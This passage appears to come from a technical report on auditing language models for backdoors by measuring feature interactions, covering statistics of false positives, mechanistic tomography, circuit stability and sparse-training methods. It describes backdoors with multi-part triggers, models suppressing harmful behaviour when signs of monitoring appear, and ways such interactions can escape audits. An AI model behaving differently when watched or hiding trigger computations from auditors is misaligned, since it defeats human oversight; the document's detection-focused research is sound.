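To test whether the methods can detect dangerous behaviour, researchers would need model organisms with known triggers of different lengths, and otherwise identical models without a trigger. They should include a regression on all pairs as a comparison, to show any benefit from higher orders. They should also vary the proportion of features the masks keep, because no single proportion suits both long triggers and redundant ones.

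Some prompts should contain both a complete trigger and a sign of monitoring that suppresses the behaviour. The model would behave well on the intact prompt, but masks that removed the sign and kept the trigger would reveal the behaviour. For a three-part trigger, about 6% of masks that keep half of the features would do this, or roughly 300 out of 5,000.

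## Sampling error, false positives and when to stop adding terms

A search for interactions always returns a ranking, even if nothing in the model interacts, so an auditor needs to know how large an interaction can appear by chance alone. Chance has almost no effect on a single prompt with fixed replacement values, because the model gives the same four outputs every time and they determine a pair's interaction exactly. Error arises when the auditor generalizes from a sample of prompts, or when the runs contain something random, such as a sampled answer.

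### How error grows with order

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the output within one condition, such as "first feature removed, second intact". Variances of independent errors add up, whether the calculation adds or subtracts the runs. An effect of order $k$ combines $2^k$ runs, so its variance is $2^k s^2$, or $2s^2$ for a single feature and $4s^2$ for a pair. With $m$ prompts in each condition, the standard error is

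$$\mathrm{SE} = s\,\sqrt{\frac{2^k}{m}}$$

Suppose $s$ is 1 logit and the auditor wants a standard error of 0.025, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05. A pair then needs 6,400 prompts in each of four conditions, or 25,600 runs.

| Order | Conditions | Prompts per condition | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 4 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| 3 | 8 | 12,800 | 102,400 |
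| 5 | 32 | 51,200 | 1,638,400 |

These figures assume different prompts in each condition. Using the same prompts in every condition takes far fewer runs, because half of the runs are added and half are subtracted, so anything they share cancels. If outputs on the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$ between conditions, the variance falls to $2^k s^2(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.9$, the pair needs 2,560 runs instead of 25,600.

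Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the same 1,000 prompt pairs in every condition. They report an interaction of −2.52 ± 0.08 logits (95% interval) between GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit and the model's other heads. The three damages used to calculate it had intervals of ±0.14, ±0.08 and ±0.15. If these had come from separate sets of prompts, the interaction's interval would have been about ±0.22, and narrowing it to ±0.08 would have taken seven or eight times as many prompts. With the same design, they could distinguish an interaction of only −0.004 logits between two heads from zero.

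Pairing can't remove real differences between prompts. An interval of ±0.08 from 1,000 prompt pairs implies that the interaction itself had a standard deviation of about 1.3 logits across pairs.

An average can also hide rare behaviour. If two features together add 10 logits to a harmful answer on one prompt in a thousand and have no joint effect otherwise, their average interaction is 0.01, well below the standard error of 0.025. An auditor looking for rare behaviour should examine the prompts with the largest interactions as well as the mean.

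### Why shared masks help

A Möbius coefficient uses only the runs in which every feature outside its set is absent, while a Fourier coefficient uses every run, adding half of the outputs and subtracting the other half. With ten features, one run for each of the 1,024 masks and $s = 1$, every Fourier coefficient has a standard error of 0.03, whatever its order. Möbius coefficients from the same runs have standard errors of 2 for a pair, 5.7 for a set of five and 32 for the set of all ten.

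This is why Kang and colleagues based SPEX on Fourier coefficients. They report that the algorithm in *Learning to Understand* (2024), which searched for Möbius coefficients, fails in practice because it amplifies noise. One version of that algorithm was designed for noisy outputs, but it assumed a fixed signal-to-noise ratio.

The Fourier basis has no advantage for measuring a single set the auditor has already chosen. An AND of $d$ features with an effect of 1 has Fourier coefficients of size $1/2^d$. The ratio of signal to standard error is $\sqrt{N}/(2^d s)$ whether the auditor uses all $N$ runs to estimate one of those coefficients or that set's Möbius coefficient. The advantage of shared masks is that the same runs also measure all the other sets.

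The Möbius basis may still be worth using when outputs are nearly free of noise. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses each mask based on earlier results. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the order of the interactions, instead of doubling with each order. But the algorithm discards a group of candidate sets when their coefficients sum to exactly zero. Noisy sums are almost never exactly zero, so an auditor would have to choose a cut-off below which to treat them as zero, and could discard a real interaction at an early step.

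### Testing a million pairs

An auditor who tests 10,000 feature pairs in each of 100 heads runs a million tests. If none of the pairs interacts, about 50,000 will still appear to at the 5% level. The largest estimate will typically be about five standard errors from zero, or 0.12 logits at the precision above, and the auditor will probably be able to think of an explanation for it even though it arose by chance.

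The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For a million pairs, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 5.45 standard errors, or 0.136 logits. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%, but the auditor will miss many real interactions.

A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the pairs that the auditor reports. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For a 10% rate, it finds the last p-value that is no larger than 0.1 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The auditor reports that pair and every pair before it.

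Suppose 1,000 of the million pairs interact, each with an effect of five standard errors. Uncorrected tests would find nearly all of them, along with about 50,000 false positives. A Bonferroni correction would find about 330, with almost no false positives. Controlling the false discovery rate at 10% would find about 860, with about 95 false positives. That error rate is reasonable for choosing which pairs to investigate further, but too high for evidence that a particular model has a backdoor.

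The method's guarantee holds when errors are independent or positively correlated in some ways. Errors for pairs that share a feature or come from the same masks may be correlated in other ways. A version that holds under any correlation makes the thresholds about 14 times stricter for a million tests.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate for single SAE features with knockoffs, a method that gives each feature a synthetic copy with the same correlations with other features but no connection of its own to the labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its copy. The study suggests that researchers could report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". This overstates the guarantee, which limits the average share of false positives over many repetitions of a study, so the share in any one list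 can be higher than 10%.

Splitting the prompts is simpler. The auditor screens all pairs on one sample, keeps perhaps the top 200 and tests only those on new prompts. With 200 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 3.66 standard errors instead of 5.45. The new prompts also give a fairer estimate of each interaction's size, because some pairs rank high in the screen partly through sampling error that inflates their estimates. With paired prompts and $\rho = 0.9$, confirming 200 pairs at a standard error of 0.025 would take 512,000 runs, or about two hours at the speed of the Llama experiment on groups of heads. The screen can use little compute, but any pair it drops is never tested on the new prompts.

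### When zero is the wrong comparison

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions that appeared to respond, because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the problem with BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several directions in the random model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive.

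A simple classifier trained on the random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations but not this result. The baseline should therefore be a randomised network, not zero. The same applies to interactions, since the softmax and normalisation can produce them in any transformer, trained or not.

Twenty random networks are enough for a simple test. If the largest interaction in the trained model exceeds the largest in each of the 20, measured on a comparable scale, the p-value is 1/21, just under 5%. Testing each of a million pairs separately at the Bonferroni threshold would require about 20 million random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends other comparisons, including partly trained checkpoints and networks with only some layers randomised.

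With enough prompts, almost any pair of features will show an interaction detectably different from zero, so the auditor should decide in advance how large an interaction has to be to matter. An auditor who finds no interactions should also state how large one had to be to be detected. With a million tests and a standard error of 0.025 logits, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting an average interaction of about 0.16 logits, so finding none is only weak evidence against smaller ones.

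### Mechanistic tomography

These tests don't tell an auditor whether pairs are needed to predict what the model will do. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, proposes a procedure for deciding this. It writes the results of a series of interventions as

$$\tilde y = A x + w$$

Each row of $A$ records how far one intervention moves each component, $x$ contains the unknown effects, and $w$ is everything the linear prediction misses. An intervention that changes only heads 2 and 5 gives one weighted sum of their effects. Several interventions with different weights give enough equations to separate the two effects.

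The auditor first chooses the components, the prompts and the size of intervention that matters for the audit, then starts with the additive map that takes the least compute. With access to gradients, one backward pass gives a first estimate of every component's effect. Without gradients, the auditor changes several components at a time and solves the resulting equations for the individual effects. The auditor then tests the map on held-out interventions, which are combinations not used to fit it.

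If the predictions are poor, the auditor tries a small correction before adding terms. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, gradients overestimated the effect of large interventions, and the additive map reached an average held-out $R^2$ of 0.818. Multiplying the whole map by one fitted number raised this to 0.960, and eight test interventions were enough to reach 0.948. Erramilli defines a map's calibration dimension as the smallest number of such corrections that makes it adequate. The auditor adds pairwise terms only if the error remains above the noise and these terms reduce it reproducibly.

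**Intervention size.** Large interventions take the model into regions where its response is no longer linear, while small ones produce changes that noise can swamp. If $\varepsilon$ is the size of the intervention and the auditor divides the measured change by $\varepsilon$, Erramilli's bound on the error of the additive prediction is

$$|w| \le \frac{L\kappa^2}{2}\,\varepsilon + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \nu$$

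Here $L$ limits the curvature of the model's response, $\kappa^2$ is the average squared distance that an intervention with $\varepsilon = 1$ moves the activations, $\tau$ is error in the raw change, and $\nu$ is sampling error that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The best size is

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{L\kappa^2}}$$

If $L\kappa^2 = 2$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the best size is 0.1, and the first two terms add up to 0.2. At a size of 1 or 0.01, they add up to 1.01. Erramilli offers the formula as a guide to design and didn't estimate these constants for a real model.

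The trade-off is different for pairs, because the auditor wants to measure the curvature itself. For small interventions, a single effect shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and a pair's interaction in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore requires four times as many prompts for a single effect and 16 times as many for a pair.

First-order tests can miss an interaction entirely. Suppose the output depends on two components only through the product of their changes. Changing either one alone then has no effect, and the gradient for both is zero at the starting point. Repeating these measurements won't reveal the interaction. The auditor has to change both components together or measure second derivatives.

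**Aliasing.** Allowing for pairs adds one column to the equations for each pair, and different columns can become indistinguishable. If every intervention removes heads 2 and 5 together or leaves both in place, the columns for head 2, head 5 and their interaction are identical. A joint effect of 6 could then belong to either head or only to the pair. Repeating the same masks doesn't help, so some masks must remove one head without the other. (SPEX merges coefficients too, but deliberately.)

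Erramilli tested these points on an artificial system with 64 components. Of the 2,080 possible single and pair terms, two single terms and two pair terms had real effects. Every method without pair terms had a held-out $R^2$ below 0.5, even with plenty of data. A method with pair terms found the right pairs and predicted the effects of new interventions well after 64 to 72 combined interventions. Testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016 interventions.

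Finding the pairs was easier than measuring them. At the smaller of two intervention sizes, the method still identified the right pairs with five times as much noise as it could tolerate when predicting outputs. At the larger size, it tolerated four to five times as much noise as at the smaller size for either purpose. In another test, an irrelevant component changed in step with a real one during fitting, and adding masks that broke this pattern helped rule it out. Erramilli didn't test the harder case of a false pair that changes in step with a real one.

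Whether an auditor needs pairs also depends on the choice of features. Erramilli examined transformers compiled from short programs that detect an "A" followed by a "B". An additive map fit perfectly when the features included the finished detector. When they included only "previous token is A" and "current token is B", the map explained about half of the variation, and adding pairs restored a perfect fit. An auditor who finds that pairs are unnecessary may have a dictionary in which one feature already stands for the dangerous combination.

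### One model that needed pairs and one that didn't

Erramilli measured the logit difference on the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, grouping the three name movers, the eight backup heads and the two negative name movers. Removing the negative name movers raised the logit difference by 2.270 on average, and removing the name movers lowered it by 0.304. If these effects were additive, removing both groups would raise it by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136 because the negative name movers have much less to counteract once the name movers are gone. The interaction of 1.830 had a 95% interval of 1.569 to 2.076. Replacing head outputs with zeros instead of averages gave a similar result.

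Erramilli then tried to predict the effect of removing 239 subsets of these heads. An additive model with a flexible response for each group had an average error of 0.386 logits and an $R^2$ of 0.752. Adding an interaction term between name movers and negative name movers reduced the error to 0.259 and raised $R^2$ to 0.887. Including terms for all three pairs of groups reduced the error to 0.236. The predictive test used only one sentence template, so its narrow intervals don't account for changes in wording.

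In a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Erramilli measured how strongly the model favoured the opening words of a refusal over those of a compliant answer. Erramilli changed the model's activations along eight directions that separate harmful from harmless requests, one in each of eight layers. The test used 128 new combinations of these changes on 224 new prompts, at an intervention size between the two used for fitting. The additive map reached a held-out $R^2$ of 0.983. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of directions barely changed $R^2$ (0.9835) and increased the average error by 0.29%.

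The interval for the change in error ran from 3.56% worse to 5.65% better. Erramilli had decided in advance that a 5% improvement would matter, so the result doesn't rule out a useful gain from pairs. All eight directions also represent roughly the same contrast, so the experiment didn't test whether a harmful request interacts with something different, such as a sign of monitoring. Individual effects were far from sufficient when Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B.

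The GPT-2 results also show why it is risky to stop adding terms when held-out error is low. On the same sentence template, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.055 logits more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each group alone. Yet adding this pair to the predictive model reduced the average error by only 0.008, because few of the tested subsets came close to removing both groups completely. The stopping rule can miss a backdoor for the same reason. An auditor should therefore include suspected dangerous combinations in the held-out set and report the error on them separately.

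### How stable discovered circuits are

Many audits would measure interactions only within a circuit that another method had already found. If that circuit changes with the sample or the settings, the list of interactions changes too.

The published circuit for the "Mary and John" task recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, a measure of its faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that other reasonable ways of ablating the rest of the model gave faithfulness scores above 100% or below 0%. The scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent.

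Part of this variation comes from dividing by small numbers. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 1, dividing the averages gives 112%, while averaging the two percentages gives 545%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) also attributes extreme scores on single prompts mostly to the metric rather than to defects in the circuit. An interaction expressed as a share of the total effect has the same problem, so it is safer to report it in logits.

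The correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled transformer in which one connection carried only position information. The connection counted as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroyed that information, but not when its activation was replaced with one from another prompt, which left the information intact. Three search methods had appeared to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

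Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change from sample to sample. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, scoring each connection with several gradient-based forms of attribution patching. When they measured a connection's importance in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was typically about half the mean. With the gradient method, it often exceeded the mean. Circuit searches keep the connections with the highest average scores, so a small error in an average can add a connection to the circuit or remove it.

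The researchers compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Resampling the same prompts with replacement gave an average of 0.561, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. New prompts from the same source gave 0.790 and paraphrased prompts 0.799. The last figure is not quite comparable, because they didn't paraphrase one of the three tasks.

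Settings could matter even more. On a task that requires completing a year with a later one, two configurations gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the instruction-tuned Llama. Each circuit matched the full model's answer on about 80% of prompts, but they shared only three connections, for an index of 0.086. On the "Mary and John" task, one pair of circuits shared a single connection. Both of those circuits disagreed with the full model on about 70% or more of the prompts, so neither described it well, and their small overlap is weaker evidence of instability.

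Better estimates can remove some of this variation. The usual improved version of attribution patching averages gradients at steps between one prompt and the other, giving each step equal weight. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. Across several models and tasks, their circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as those from the older method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same when the examples used to find it change.

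Other variation is real. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also discusses evidence that some instability reflects systematic differences between templates. An average over mixed templates can be stable from sample to sample and still not describe any single template. Two different circuits can also both be correct when heads back each other up, because a search may keep either head. More prompts won't settle the choice between the circuits, but removing both heads will show whether they substitute for each other.

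### What a report must state

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. There is no similar convention for interactions. For others to be able to judge a claim about them, a report should state:

- the output measured, the interaction index and whether a positive sign means a larger joint effect or more joint damage
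- the features or components considered, how the auditor chose them, and the number of pairs or larger sets tested, including those discarded
- the baseline and the size of the interventions
- the number of prompts and templates, and whether the same prompts went through every condition
- each interaction in the units of the output, with a confidence interval and the sources of variation that it covers
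- the correction for multiple tests, and whether the result held on new prompts
- the held-out error with and without interactions, and how often the held-out interventions included the combinations of most concern
- how much the list changes when the auditor resamples the prompts or changes the ablation method, the estimator or the cut-off
- what the same analysis finds in a randomised network
- the smallest interaction that the audit could reliably have detected, and on what share of prompts it would have had to occur

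## Models trained to have fewer interactions

An auditor with a million feature pairs to test needs large samples and strict thresholds, and can still miss a rare trigger. A developer could instead train the model to have fewer interactions to measure. Researchers have tried this mainly by removing most of the attention links between tokens or by setting most of the weights to zero. Both changes can make circuits much smaller, but neither guarantees fewer interactions between features.

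### Sparse post-training of attention

Because softmax weights are always positive, an ordinary head never ignores a token completely. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to each link between a query token $t$ and a key token $s$. The gate $G_{t,s}$ is 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and the head's output becomes

$$h_t = \sum_{s\le t} G_{t,s}\,A_{t,s}\,W_O W_V\,x_s, \qquad P(G_{t,s}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q_t^\top k_s}}$$

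Training minimises the expected number of open gates, on condition that the loss $L$ (the model's average error in predicting the next token) stays at or below a target $\tau$. A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the condition:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_\theta\ \Big[\sum \mathbb{E}[G_{t,s}] + \lambda\,(L-\tau)\Big]$$

When the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and training focuses on closing links. When the loss rises above it, $\lambda$ grows and training prioritizes accuracy. The gates use the queries and keys the model already has, so training can start from an existing model.

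The researchers retrained all of GPT-2's weights on texts of 64 tokens. For OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they used texts of 512 tokens and trained only small additions to the weight matrices. After training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo used 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, compared with an original loss of 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, compared with 2.25. These small increases are equivalent to about 2% and 4% higher perplexity. A version of Llama 3.2 1B with a context of 8,192 tokens also kept about 0.4% of its links and found facts hidden in long texts as well as a dense version did.

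These percentages exaggerate the change, because most links in the original models carry almost no attention. Circuit size is better evidence. Draye and colleagues ranked heads and links by the effect of patching each one, then counted how many they had to keep to recover 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. To copy a string of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the training and 9 after. In the other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links.

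They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared attribution graphs. To account for 90% of the influence of one feature on another, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer combinations of a head and a pair of tokens, and 3.4 times fewer heads. Identifying the responsible heads took minutes per graph instead of hours. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model.

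An auditor would still have many QK terms to read. Each of those five heads used one pair of tokens, so with 100 active features per token, the five pairs would have 50,000 terms in total. The study didn't count these terms.

The gates can also create interactions. Suppose two QK terms each add 6 to $q_t^\top k_s$ and everything else adds up to −8. The gate then opens with probability 0.0003 with neither term, 0.12 with either and 0.98 with both, so the terms have an interaction of 0.74 even though they add linearly in the score. The softmax ignores terms that add the same amount to every token's score, but these terms can now open or close gates. Because the gate acts after the softmax, a token whose gate is closed still competes for attention. A sign of monitoring could therefore weaken a head's response to a trigger even when the sign's own gate is closed.

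### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models from scratch on Python code. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be non-zero.

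For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task when they held everything else at its average. They measured circuit size by counting connections, meaning non-zero weights between individual neurons, attention channels and residual-stream channels. At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

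One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In an early MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and copies the quotation mark's type to the end of the string. The head's query is constant, so an auditor can easily see why it attends where it does.

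Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a "bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. This explanation predicts that a very long list will dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and the model did make this error. Very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Much of the difference comes from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the general-purpose cores that can handle scattered non-zero weights.

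Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. To test the translation, they changed the sparse model's channel that encodes quotation mark type and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used a four-layer dense model, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

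Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on three language tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, but only some sparse models did on the third. The search for small circuits could also find circuits that the model doesn't use. In a nonsense task, the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes was enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the right pronoun.

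In another circuit, the head that found the name had lost its attention pattern and averaged over all tokens. It still worked because the remaining value channels responded almost only to names. Drori also pruned a model 100 times on sentences containing one male and one female name, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori attributes this to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself.

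Sparse models also did better in a test that didn't use pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when that weight mattered, and checked the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. All the sampled weights were in MLP layers, and removing weights one at a time can't measure what two of them do together.

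### Layers with interactions in the weights

An alternative is to keep all the interactions but make them easier to calculate. In an ordinary MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and the interaction between two inputs depends on everything else that is active. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using layers that multiply two linear maps of the same input instead:

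$$\text{MLP}(x) = P\,\big[(Wx)\odot(Vx)\big], \qquad u^\top\text{MLP}(x) = x^\top B_u\,x$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $u$ is any output direction the auditor cares about, and $B_u$ is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights. With a zero baseline, two features with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ have the interaction $2a_i a_j\,d_i^\top B_u d_j$. This is the MLP counterpart of a QK term, and a single layer has no higher-order interactions.

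Calculating interactions from weights could also lead to guarantees about unseen inputs, which tests on sample prompts can't provide. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) makes a similar suggestion. If an explanation covers all of $B_u$ except a remainder $R$, the part it leaves out can never exceed $\|R\|\,\|x\|^2$, whatever the text. This bound assumes the worst possible input, so the remainder would have to be very small for the guarantee to be useful.

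Switching to bilinear layers seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) reports that bilinear layers perform about as well as the gated layers common in current models, and that TinyLlama-1.1B can be fine-tuned into a bilinear variant. *Reading Why* (2026) replaced the bilinear layer in a small text model built entirely from polynomials with a standard layer. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the words' scores no longer added up exactly to the model's output.

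These advantages are greatest when each layer is analysed separately. Two consecutive bilinear layers can produce fourth-order interactions, and ten can produce interactions of order 1,024. Softmax attention and normalisation reintroduce the usual complications. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) avoids most of these complications by using a language model with bilinear attention and no MLPs, but that model has only two layers.

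### Links, weights and feature interactions

"Sparsity" can mean having few attention links, few non-zero weights or few feature interactions, and a model can be sparse in one of these ways without being sparse in the others. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting head has very few non-zero weights but attends equally to every token, so it has as many attention links as possible. Draye and colleagues' models have few attention links but dense weights.

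A layer that only adds up its inputs can have millions of non-zero weights and no interactions. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\ x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ has only three non-zero input weights, but its inputs interact. If each input is 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 when all three are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is enough for a backdoor with a three-part trigger.

Weight sparsity limits how many pairs of residual-stream channels an attention head can compare. Gao and colleagues' main models have 2,048 residual channels and heads with 16 query and key channels. A dense head can compare any of the 4.2 million pairs of residual channels. If each query and key channel reads only four residual channels, the head can compare at most 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 pairs. Leo Gao argues more generally in *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity* that few weights mean few connections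 between features, provided the features are the model's own neurons and channels. But a few connections can still carry a high-order interaction, as in the three-input neuron.

Removing weights from a finished model may not simplify its decisions. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned 70% or 90% of the weights in an image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The circuits for individual classes then had about three and nine times fewer weights, respectively, but only because the pruning had removed weights everywhere. The circuits' share of all nodes was slightly higher than in the dense model, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Gao and colleagues also counted connections, so the 16-fold reduction in their circuits could be partly automatic in the same way. But Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, so this effect probably doesn't explain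 the whole reduction.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that small circuits still contain interactions. Its method repeatedly removes the least important connections between heads and MLPs and trains the model to carry out one chosen behaviour through the rest. Across 32 combinations of model and task, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than the best ones found without training. Senthil Kumar then tested 48 of these circuits by removing each pair of connections. Every circuit, even those with only three connections, contained at least one interacting pair, and a connection typically interacted with about seven others.

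| Study | What the researchers made sparse | What they counted afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draye and colleagues | attention links between tokens | heads and links in circuits | 1.4 to 6.8 times fewer heads, 5.4 to 97 times fewer links |
| Gao and colleagues | weights, during training | connections in circuits | about 16 times fewer |
| Zhang | weights, after training | weights and nodes in circuits | 3 to 9 times fewer weights, slightly more nodes |
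| Senthil Kumar | connections between heads and MLPs | connections, and joint effects of pairs | 8.1 times fewer connections, interactions in every circuit tested |

None of these studies counted QK terms, so whether sparse training reduces the number of large ones is still unknown.

### One function, three counts

Even a direct count of interactions depends on the features an auditor uses. Take three features along perpendicular directions and the function

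$$f = 9\,x_1x_2$$

It has one interaction, between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Now describe the same activations with three other perpendicular directions, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, chosen so that

$$x_1 = \frac{2y_1+2y_2-y_3}{3}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{-y_1+2y_2+2y_3}{3}$$

Multiplying out gives

$$f = -2y_1^2+4y_2^2-2y_3^2 \;+\; 2y_1y_2+5y_1y_3+2y_2y_3$$

A squared term involves only one feature, so it counts as an individual effect, but all three pairs of features now interact. With $z_1=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2=(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ as the features, the function becomes $4.5\,(z_1^2-z_2^2)$ and has no interactions. The number of interactions is therefore one, three or zero depending on which features are used, even though the output is the same for every input.

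For a single output direction, using the eigenvectors of $B_u$ always reduces a bilinear layer's interaction count to zero in this way. The description with the lowest count isn't necessarily the most useful. If $x_1$ stands for a harmful request and $x_2$ for a trigger, an auditor would want to see the one interaction between them, but the $z$ directions replace it with two squares that have no obvious meaning.

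The same thing happens in trained models, as when Ma and colleagues rotated their SAE features. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) show how a dense layer can mix simple parts together. They trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active at a token, and most of the neurons they examined had a clear meaning. They then trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, so an apparent interaction between two dense neurons could come from any of thousands of pairs of original neurons.

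Rewriting an existing model's weights can also lower the interaction count, without making the original model any simpler. Yan and colleagues applied their sparse weight factors to existing models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. When they replaced one matrix at a time, circuits generally needed fewer connections than with transcoders that preserved the model's predictions equally well. In some models, an auditor may not need a new dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features.

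### What a low count can mean

A low interaction count may mean that the model really computes something simpler. This is more convincing if the count stays low with other dictionaries and other kinds of ablation, and if the explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs. The explanation of the bracket-counting circuit passes the prediction test, since it led to an attack that worked.

It may instead mean that the dictionary suits the model. A single feature can represent a whole combination, as the finished detector does in Erramilli's compiled transformers. A dictionary can even make a complicated computation look simple. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. The rewritten version matches the model's behaviour but not the steps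 that produced it. Draye and colleagues' attribution graphs rely on the same kind of transcoder, so their comparison would be worth repeating with another dictionary.

The measure may also be unable to detect the interactions that remain. Counting open links misses competition in the softmax, and counting pairs misses a three-part trigger when the background is empty. Searches for small circuits have another weakness, because they can select components to remove so that the resulting errors cancel. A commenter on Drori's post recommends removing random or adversarially chosen subsets instead, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they decompose weights.

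Sparse training may also have moved interactions from attention into the MLPs. Draye and colleagues' training could change the weights of both, but their circuit counts covered only attention. Suppose a head in the original model attends to a trigger only when the current token contains a harmful request. After sparse training, a head might copy the trigger to the current token whether or not it contains a harmful request, and the next MLP might combine the two features. The interaction in the attention score would be gone, but the features would have the same joint effect on the answer.

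The same shift has happened with other measures. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that in models trained with an activation function meant to give each neuron a single meaning, layer normalisation let features keep mixing out of sight. Gao and colleagues deliberately gave their sparse models one dense part, a table of 4.2 million numbers for predicting the next token from the current one. The table is easy to understand, but it does work that the sparse weights would otherwise have to do. In an SAE, the equivalent hiding places are the error term and features active on almost every token.

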